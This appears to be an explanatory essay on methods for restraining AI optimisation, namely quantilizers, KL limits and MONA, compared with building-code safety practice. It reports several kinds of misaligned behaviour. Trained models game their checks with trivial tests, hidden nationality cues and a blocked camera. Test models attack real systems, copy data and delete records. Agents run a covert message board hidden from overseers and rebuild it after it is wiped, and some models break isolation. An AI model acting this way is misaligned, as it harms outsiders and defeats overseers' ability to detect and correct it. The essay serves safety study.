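Each step down multiplies the risk by ten and adds less to the score than the step before. The operator cannot tell from the last column that the harmful plan has taken over. Demski and Garrabrant describe this danger, in which lowering *q* seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. They also ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. If administrators wrote the harmful kind of plan 1 time in 100, the best 1 percent of plans could all be harmful. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open when an agent could set its own cut-off as it learns.

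*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) identifies another condition. The score may overrate actions by any amount, but it must not underrate them by more than some fixed amount. Otherwise, trusted people might do well on average only because large unscored benefits offset large unscored harms, and a quantilizer could select the harms without the benefits. If the score can be wrong by any amount in both directions, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

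### Many choices in a row

The factor of 100 applies to a single choice. If an AI makes several choices, and each can do harm only by itself and not in combination with the others, the expected total harm is still at most 100 times what trusted people would cause in the same situations. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm. It makes a similar assumption, that the harms are independent.

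Suppose a fraud requires five steps, and an honest clerk takes each step 1 time in 100 for unrelated, innocent reasons. The clerk would complete the sequence by accident 1 time in 10 billion. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 can make each step 100 times as likely, and so the full sequence 100⁵, or 10 billion, times as likely. If the fraudulent steps score best, it commits the fraud every time. Over *n* choices, the factor can reach (1/q)ⁿ.

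To keep the factor for the whole sequence at 100, the designer must be far less selective at each step. With five choices, the quantilizer must pick from the best 40 percent of actions each time. With 100 choices, it must pick from the best 95 percent, which is close to plain imitation. The designer could instead apply *q* once, to complete plans, but finding the best 1 percent of year-long plans takes at least a hundred examples of a trusted year's work.

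An AI might also escape the limit by building another AI. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to an optimiser if trusted people would find that bizarre. Demski and Garrabrant see no special reason for a quantilizer to preserve the limit in the systems it builds. Whether it would build an optimiser depends on what trusted people do, and engineers write optimising software all the time. If they do so in 1 percent of cases and those cases score best, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 will always do it.

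### Tests of quantilizers

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, giving the AI a score that did not quite match what the designer wanted. The quantilizers learned from recordings of people performing each task.

| Task | Score | What an optimiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley to a finishing line | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
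| Make a one-legged robot hop forward | Forward lean | Leaned over and fell | Much better with *q* at 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Play video pinball without trapping the ball | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers did better than the optimisers on all three tasks, but clearly beat plain imitation on only one. The theoretical guarantee covers only the pinball task, where the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, possibly because there were too few examples. Carey had 3,835 recordings of the robot but only 380 of pinball, so the best 1 percent of pinball games was about four. A small *q* gives the AI less to learn from as well as increasing the risk.

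### A limit on divergence

Developers more often limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one policy departs from another. If π(a) is the probability that the AI takes action *a* and τ(a) the probability that the trusted policy takes it, then

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a)/τ(a))

Divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. An AI that always takes an action trusted people take 1 time in 100 has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. If trusted people would never take an action, any policy that sometimes takes it has an infinite divergence, so any finite limit rules out that policy.

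A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 also stays within 4.6 nats, but the KL limit is looser because it caps an average. If trusted people would choose a disastrous action once in a billion times, the quantilizer chooses it at most once in 10 million. An AI with a limit of 4.6 nats can choose it about a quarter of the time, as long as it otherwise acts as those people would.

Language models made this method common. A developer first trains a model to predict text written by people, then trains it further by reinforcement learning, where it tries actions and adjusts to earn more reward. In this second stage, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows as the model diverges from the original model. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reports that every leading language model of the time used some version of this method.

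The original model, however, is only an imitation of people. Suppose a clerk would never pay an invoice that lacks an order number, and an imitation trained on the clerk's records gives that action a probability of 1 in 1,000. The imitation is excellent by the usual measure, since the clerk's policy diverges from it by only 0.001 nats. But an AI that always pays such invoices is 6.9 nats from the imitation and infinitely far from the clerk. A limit on divergence from the imitation may therefore look strict and still permit something the clerk would never do.

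### Situations that have never occurred

Cohen and colleagues proved that better data do not remove this weakness. Their theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that might describe the clerk's behaviour. The imitator halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and updates the weights as records come in.

1. Take any program that fits the clerk's records so far.
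2. Write a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, such as the first invoice in a new currency. From then on, the twin pursues the highest possible reward.
3. The twin needs extra code to describe the event, the reward and a search for high-reward behaviour. To keep the numbers small, suppose this takes 20 bits. The twin then starts with 1/2²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original program's weight.
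4. Because the event has not happened yet, both programs have predicted the records equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays the same however many records there are.
5. When the event occurs, the imitator gives a probability of at least about a millionth to the pursuit of maximum reward. The AI can switch to that behaviour at a one-off cost of at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, and continue for as long as it likes.

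If maximum reward requires something terrible, such as seizing control of the system that issues the reward, the limit must be tight enough to rule out a switch to that behaviour. More data help only by using up the simple events, so that any new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues show that the description length of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without bound.

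The theorem shows that such a policy exists within the limit, but it doesn't show that training would find it. No real computer can run the idealised imitator, and a real search program would take far more than 20 bits, so a tight limit might still exclude it. A weaker form of the reasoning still applies to any careful imitator. In a new situation, a good imitator's predictions of what the clerk would do are uncertain, and the AI can exploit that uncertainty.

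### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An AI agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the original Mixtral model played the student. The agent earned reward when a separate program judged the student's replies positive in tone. They limited the agent's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They had first tried the usual fixed penalty, but it made no difference once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward.

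With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program scored each empty reply as neutral, which earned half marks. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it fell silent less consistently. It used most of its allowance in the first few replies. Once a conversation contains several silences, the original model gives further silence a high probability, so staying silent uses almost none of the allowance.

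An allowance of 10 nats lets the agent permanently adopt any behaviour that the original model would show in 1 out of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps ignoring a student, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the model of it. Another language model compared pairs of transcripts and rated the original model's teacher above the 20-nat teacher in 89 percent of them, and above the 10-nat teacher in 85 percent.

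The silences were no rarer in longer conversations, although these spread the same allowance over more words. A developer who looks only at the average divergence per word could therefore miss a complete change of behaviour near the start.

The experiment confirms that an agent can switch a model to simple behaviour that people would not show, with only a small measured divergence from the model's original behaviour. It did not test the part of the theorem about unprecedented events. The researchers discarded one of four 10-nat runs because its agent had not learned to earn much reward, so the results describe agents whose training succeeded.

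### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative in which the imitator keeps a set of plausible descriptions of the clerk and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

Suppose that, for a familiar invoice, one description of the clerk gives a 98 percent chance of paying and a 2 percent chance of refusing, while another gives 97 and 3. The imitator takes the lowest figure for each action, 97 and 2, and asks for help the remaining 1 percent of the time. For the first invoice in a new currency, the descriptions might give 90 and 10, and 20 and 80. The lowest figures are then 20 and 10, so the imitator asks 70 percent of the time. If any plausible description gives payment a probability of zero, so does the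 imitator, and the AI cannot pay under any finite KL limit.

As long as the plausible set contains the true description of the clerk, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the clerk would. A limit on divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit applied to the clerk. The imitator asks for help less often as it learns. An earlier result shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so the imitator cannot keep asking at a fixed rate for ever.

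This repairs the theory, but Cohen and colleagues could not test it because nobody had found a practical way to compute such an imitator. An obvious approximation is to train several models and take the lowest probability. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all leave out the same explanation of the clerk's behaviour. They also accept some loss of capability, and describe their approach as a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but not to the best performance possible.

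### Approval of each step

KL limits restrict actions according to how unusual they are. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object that an action's unusualness has no direct connection with how dangerous it is or how hard it is to supervise. An extra zero on a payment may be a common slip and so use up few nats of the limit, while a harmless but odd turn of phrase uses up more. The researchers' own method, also called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), was developed at Google DeepMind and keeps an AI close to what an overseer understands and approves of.

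In ordinary reinforcement learning, the AI adjusts each action to increase the total reward from that point to the end of the task. It can therefore learn to take an early step whose only purpose is to make a later evaluation easier to fool. Under MONA, the AI adjusts each action to increase only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. The AI can still learn long plans, because the overseer rewards steps that look useful for later. But it gains nothing by preparing a trick that the overseer does not recognise as useful, even if the trick would work.

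Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on three tasks. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024.

In the programming task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for valid, correct tests and for code that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and poor code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Under MONA, its measured reward was lower and its code was better.

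In the loan task, the model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the new text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than an identical Welsh applicant's. A program that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. Under MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

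The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects the box going in. An agent with ordinary training blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes for double the reward. An agent trained with MONA pushes in one. When the researchers let the MONA agent plan further ahead, it began to block the camera. When they made the approval less accurate, it needed to plan further ahead to succeed at all, but even with very inaccurate approval, some planning lengths gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

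A fourth experiment, with bidders in an auction, was inconclusive. Ordinary training did not produce the stable collusion that the researchers had expected, so the experiment could not test whether MONA would prevent it.

MONA depends on judging a step before anyone sees its results. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made. The model soon learned to influence the copy through its tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. If approval depends fully on real outcomes, MONA becomes ordinary training. The safest kind of approval rewards only steps that would help the overseer finish the task themselves, but it is also the most restrictive.

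MONA does not stop cheating within a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, or learn to flatter the overseer. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and a more capable AI can do more damage in one step.

### Capability given up

An AI trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one with ordinary training, but the difference is a poor measure of how much usefulness is lost. In the programming task, the ordinarily trained AI's extra reward came from trivial tests, and in the loan task it came from information the model was not supposed to use. The real loss of capability is in good plans that the overseer cannot recognise as good.

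Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with the Go program AlphaGo. Its 37th move in the second game against the grandmaster Lee Sedol baffled top players and looked like a blunder, but after the game experts understood that it was brilliant. An overseer approving each move in advance would have rated it poorly, so an AI trained with MONA would probably never learn to play it. In Go, this would be a loss with no safety benefit, because the rules define winning exactly and ordinary training is safe. In a task with an imperfect score, an incomprehensible plan might be a discovery or a way to score well without doing the task well, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

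In theory, there is a limit to how much capability the AI loses. If approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each possible step, and training works perfectly, the AI earns at least as much reward as the expert. It can do better because it always takes the best available next step, and people can often recognise a good step they would not have thought of. If the overseer had perfect foresight when giving approval, the AI would do as well as any AI could. The loss therefore depends on how far ahead the overseer can predict the results of a step.

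Developers could usually detect and correct cheating by the AI systems of early 2025, and Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for those systems. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise favours short planning horizons over methods that make an AI optimise less strongly. The paper predicts that weaker optimisation would bring "a significant performance cost", because it restricts all of the AI's planning, harmful or not. Both works come from Google DeepMind, so their agreement is not independent support.

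*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) measured what happens when the approval comes from a learned model. The original Camera Dropbox experiments calculated ideal approval from the behaviour the designers wanted, and no overseer could supply such approval for a real task. Heath took the first two columns of results below from the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, and ran the experiments for the third.

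| | Ordinary training | MONA, ideal approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and cheated | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Did neither | 0.7% | 0.1% | 88.1% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

The drop from 99.9 to 11.9 percent may be due to the short training shown in the last row rather than to realistic approval. An attempt at the task can last 50 steps, so an agent that keeps failing gets only about 31 attempts in 1,536 steps, while a million steps allow at least 20,000. Heath's agent may therefore have hardly begun to learn, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. The figures come from the best of the learned-approval runs, most of which Heath carried out only once for each setting.

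Training with ideal approval for 1,536 steps would show how much of the loss comes from the short training. Training with learned approval for a million steps would show whether the agent eventually masters the task or finds the camera trick.

Heath's learned approval also required someone to identify which training examples led to cheating. It subtracted the predicted chance of cheating from the predicted chance of intended behaviour, using two simple statistical models trained on 512 examples. Identifying cheating is easy when the trick is placing a box in front of a camera, but MONA is meant for tricks that the overseer cannot detect.

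## Which conditions of a building code AI plans meet

A building official can approve a beam by comparing two numbers because structural engineering meets several conditions that make the comparison reliable. The table shows which of those conditions two kinds of AI plan meet. In a bounded plan, an AI system designs a chip or controls the pumps and chemical dosing at a town's water plant. In an open-ended plan, it runs a company for years and decides what to sell, whom to hire and where to invest.

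| Condition | Ordinary building | Chip or water plant | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can state the requirement | Holds | Mostly holds | Fails, apart from some prohibitions |
| People have built and watched many similar objects | Holds | Holds for the plant, partly for its AI controller | Partly holds |
| Loads do not seek out weak points | Holds | Partly holds | Fails |
| Failure is local and teaches something | Holds | Mostly holds | Partly holds |
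| Parts give warning before they fail | Holds for ductile parts | Holds for the plant, fails for the chip | Partly holds |
| The margin has a unit | Holds | Holds | Holds only for money and time |
| The rules bind every competitor | Holds | Mostly holds | Fails so far |

### Writing the specification

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI believes that established safety practice transfers to AI. In 2021 he called rejecting it wholesale one of the dumbest mistakes a group of otherwise smart people had ever made. A year later he regretted that almost nobody in the field was saying, "We just have to sit down and actually write a damn specification." He pictured hundreds of pages listing specific behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for each area of use.

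In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes (2026) replies that nobody can write such a document for open-ended work. Byrnes is a physicist whose former colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument package for the Parker Solar Probe. They knew exactly what each part had to do, such as report a certain quantity every few milliseconds within a stated error. Their models predicted the performance of the whole from the tolerances of its components, and they designed tests whose measurements they could compare with those models. The instrument package worked the first time it entered the Sun's outer atmosphere, where nobody could have tested it beforehand.

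Byrnes then imagines an AI that does what Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody could have given him a specification for running a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. An AI running an innovative company would also take on tasks that nobody can now describe, use methods nobody has invented, and work too fast for people to follow. According to Byrnes, this is why it could create so much value.

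A building code avoids part of this difficulty because it sets limit states for the structure and does not specify what tenants do in their offices. Commenters on Byrnes's post suggest something similar for AI, such as starting from the law or listing the outcomes to prevent. Byrnes answers that a capable AI held to the letter of such a list will find loopholes, while an AI that reliably follows the spirit needs only the instruction "Don't do bad things."

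The point about loopholes is strong, but the point about the spirit goes too far. Even an honest manager needs accounting rules to know what counts as misleading investors, so a long list can help an AI that already intends to comply. Byrnes's main concern is that the list cannot give an AI that intention. He suspects a useful specification would have to describe an AI's motives rather than its actions, and he says he does not know how to produce one.

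Requirements are much easier to write for the water plant, because its operators can state the highest and lowest permitted chlorine concentration and the lowest permitted pressure in the pipes. Requirements with clear limits can still be wrong. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that a system met its safety requirements, and that the faults were in the requirements or the analysis behind them. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had dealt properly with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

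Hollander's *When is misalignment just a bug* (2026) gives a smaller example. A delivery robot stopped and kept a wheelchair user from getting off a street crossing, because nobody had specified that a robot can be unsafe while doing nothing. Hollander thinks such gaps are impossible to list beforehand, even though they are obvious once found. He expects a specification for a capable AI to start with little detail and grow through testing. Building codes grew in much the same way, but that was possible because most failures didn't bring down the rest of the city.

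### Narrow tasks first

One commenter would set whole companies aside and aim for high reliability on much narrower tasks, such as a 99.99 percent success rate against certain kinds of attack on a single response from a language model. The commenter argues that safe vehicle design is useful even though it does not solve every traffic problem. Byrnes compares the proposal to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. The car may be 99.99 percent reliable there but fail completely at high speed in cold rain.

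Even in favorable conditions, 99.99 percent reliability per decision is too low for long work. If an AI makes 10,000 decisions with independent errors, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.9999^10,000, or 37 percent. Raising that to 99 percent requires an error rate of one in a million. A commenter with long experience of large cloud systems says that beyond about 99.9 percent, each further improvement becomes far more expensive, partly because it means leaving out features that are too complicated to prove correct. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise argue that critical systems need different methods, not just more effort with ordinary ones.

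Redundancy can make review more reliable. If two reviewers each miss one fault in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. One commenter therefore proposes treating a data centre full of AI systems as a problem of building reliable institutions from unreliable members. But Foretellix's *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"* (2026) warns that a checker related to the model it checks may miss the same loopholes, even if the two never communicate.

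Hollander considers chip and self-driving car projects the best precedents. They build something new in stages, and too many remaining bugs can end the project. The verification team is separate from the design team, often larger, and has an incentive to find as many important bugs as possible each day. Senior managers then review the evidence and decide whether to deploy the product, wait, or deploy a reduced version.

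This process would suit the water plant. Byrnes has the better argument about the company, because a business that keeps inventing new work will soon use its AI in conditions where no one has tested it. The commenters' approach still has considerable value where narrow work is useful in itself. One commenter's example is an AI that only proves theorems, which could speed up mathematics without acting on much else.

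### Experience and loads that search

Engineers have long experience with pumps and filters, but much less with AI systems that control them. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a traditional safety case relies on a fixed specification, known failure modes and a design that stays the same after approval. But developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it. The supplier may also update the model without telling the plant's owner, and experience with the old version may not apply to the new one.

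Copies of a piece of software are identical, so an AI developer can observe far more of them than a steel committee can observe beams. This helps most when the copies do similar work, such as controlling hundreds of water plants. But observing a model on millions of short tasks provides little evidence about how it would behave in its fifth year of running a company.

AI plans differ from structures most in their loads, because a person or program with a goal may look for the weakest point and wind does not. Foretellix compares testing a mostly well-behaved model in unusual situations to safety work. It compares defending against a model already inclined to cheat to security work, which it calls extremely hard.

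A bounded plan limits the AI's search. If an AI designs a chip, its search ends when it submits the design, and engineers then test something that cannot react to them. The design may still contain faults that the AI selected because they pass the usual checks. The water plant's controller keeps acting, but only through a few pumps and valves, and a simple separate device can keep the chlorine dose within limits whatever the controller does. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar protection system for nuclear reactors that relies on a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, and needs no detailed model of the core. An AI that runs a company keeps searching every day and can learn how its overseers check its work.

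Foretellix cites a case at OpenAI, where AI agents ran a covert message board inside an internal store of software packages from early May 2026. OpenAI wiped the board in July without knowing it existed, and the agents rebuilt it within days by another method. According to Foretellix, nobody noticed for months because no existing check could have found it.

Its remedy is a coverage map, which records the combinations of settings, rules and situations that testers have tried. Untested combinations count as remaining risk, but the map can include only situations that somebody has thought of. Hollander also points out that when testers stop finding faults, the remaining risk may be acceptable, the testing may be stuck, or the AI may have adapted to the tests. Engineers who test beams don't have to consider the third possibility, because beams don't adapt to tests.

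### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills before release. It gives the model a fictional scenario and a target machine from which to retrieve a secret. Anthropic runs these tests without the models' usual safeguards against cyberattacks, and they are supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes seven runs that did have one. An outside partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration left the connection open, although the models were told in their instructions that there was none.

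| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put a malicious package in a public software library, then used a leaked password or key to enter a security firm's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts | Concluded that the internet was a replica, then realised its mistake and stopped |
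| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all of this. In that respect the open connection was an ordinary gross error, like a missing brace on a beam. But the instructions did not say which systems were off limits, so the only remaining protection was the models' own judgment, which was poor. Researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from several points and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the test, it took a severely harmful action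 about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the copy really was a simulation.

Two other cases show that better containment is only part of the answer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a UK AI Security Institute test that gave it internet access by design. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The OpenAI models themselves broke the approved condition, their isolation, which a load on a beam cannot do.

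A ductile beam sags before it breaks, and a water plant's sensors can show a concentration drifting towards its limit, but a chip with a faulty circuit may give no sign until a rare input produces a wrong answer. Anthropic had some warning, since it had already reported milder forms of the same behaviour, including a model that justified price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. But its checks before release did not reveal how severe the problem was. The company had never tried an exercise with no permitted solution that mixed realistic and artificial signs.

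New monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. Other new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour when Anthropic tested them. An overseer should therefore give more weight to what an AI does than to its explanation.

The failures were fairly local. Each involved a single copy of a model pursuing its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. They also led to new tests, consistent with MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), which counts investigating incidents and near misses as part of reliability engineering. But such failures are harder to detect than a collapsed bridge. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the incident from January. A later search of 481 million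 found the same four incidents and no others as serious. These findings are Anthropic's own, and it has given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to investigate independently.

If thousands of companies were managed by the same model, one fault could affect all of them at once, as happened when the same type of welded joint failed in buildings across Los Angeles in 1994. Byrnes raises a more extreme possibility, in which AI systems get a chance to entrench their power irreversibly, so that nobody could learn from the failure and try again.

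### What could serve as a margin

A beam's margin is easy to check because load and strength are measured in the same unit and a tested formula gives the strength. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) recommends that AI developers borrow safety factors, reserves and fail-safe design from other fields, since these work even when nobody can list the hazards. Its examples include a safety margin in the choice of training data, and software that hands control to a person when something unusual happens. The paper's strategies are qualitative and don't specify how large a margin should be.

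Developers' own safety policies come closer to setting a numerical safety margin. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies from 12 companies, most of which set capability thresholds, levels of ability that would pose severe risk without new protections. A buffer below the threshold is meant to give warning before a model reaches it. An early version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer". In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence.

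Models also use up such a buffer as they grow. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective computing power, meaning computing power multiplied by gains in efficiency, grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, the buffer, if measured in the same unit, lasts about ten months. If progress becomes twice as fast, growth is 81-fold a year and the buffer lasts five months. Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests to six months in 2024. In six months, effective computing power grows threefold at the first rate, which is within the buffer, but ninefold at the doubled rate, which exceeds it.

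A buffer would be hard to interpret even if it lasted. No formula converts computing power into the ability to design a weapon, so a factor of six might be a large margin or none at all. The KL limits on AI behaviour have the same problem, because they are set in nats, which do not measure harm.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has adjustable alert thresholds that should show when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google can test more often or adjust the alert. It can also update the threshold if a model sets off an alert but still seems far from the critical level. That may be reasonable, as AISC also widened its limits on steel joints after new tests. But AISC relied on a review panel, whereas Google sets the alert and decides whether to move it, consulting outside experts as needed.

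Spending caps have a clear unit. One commenter on Byrnes's post would also cap computing power and electricity, and add a power switch that isn't connected to any network. A cap of $10,000 a day limits what the AI can spend, but not what it can promise in a contract or the harm it can do by publishing customers' records. In the incident described above, Mythos 5 failed to find money for a phone number it needed to register an email address, so it used a free email service instead.

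Reversible steps provide a safety margin measured in time. Suppose treated water spends eight hours in a tank before it reaches the town, and the staff need two hours to notice a wrong dose and one hour to shut the outlet. The safety factor is 8/3, or about 2.7, and an inspector can check every number. A company could similarly hold each payment for 24 hours. This works only if reviewers spot bad payments within a day, and OpenAI's covert message board went unnoticed for at least two months. The delay also makes the AI less capable, as step-by-step approval does under MONA.

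Some steps cannot be reversed at all. Bloomfield and Rushby give the loss of secret information as an example. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked could restore deleted records from a backup, but it could not undo the copying of its users' data. A plan built from reversible steps therefore needs a list of actions that the AI may not take alone, and Byrnes's objection applies again to such a list for open-ended work.

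### Competition

A developer who follows a building code loses little to rivals, because rivals in the same city must meet the same load factors. A water plant cannot move to a town without rules. Chip makers have a competitive reason to check their designs, because they bear much of the cost of a faulty product. A company run by AI, however, could harm outsiders while its owners profit, and a rival with a less restricted AI might grow faster.

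AI developers face the same pressure. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

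Anthropic argues in its current policy that if one developer paused and the others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

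Google also says that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. When it assesses the risk of misuse, it may consider what other public models can do. If those models are just as capable and have few protections, its own release probably adds little risk.

That reasoning can be correct for each release and still produce a bad overall result. Once one developer releases a dangerous model with weak protections, the other 11 can each argue that a similar release changes little. A builder can't make the same argument, because a weak floor next door does not make a second weak floor less dangerous to the people standing on it.

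Legislation could solve this, as it did for building standards that began as private documents. According to GovAI, the companies' safety policies have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. But a building code sets the same numbers for every designer, while Anthropic recommends that each AI developer make a strong argument that its models are safe. Anthropic accepts that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good evidence, and it wants third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.
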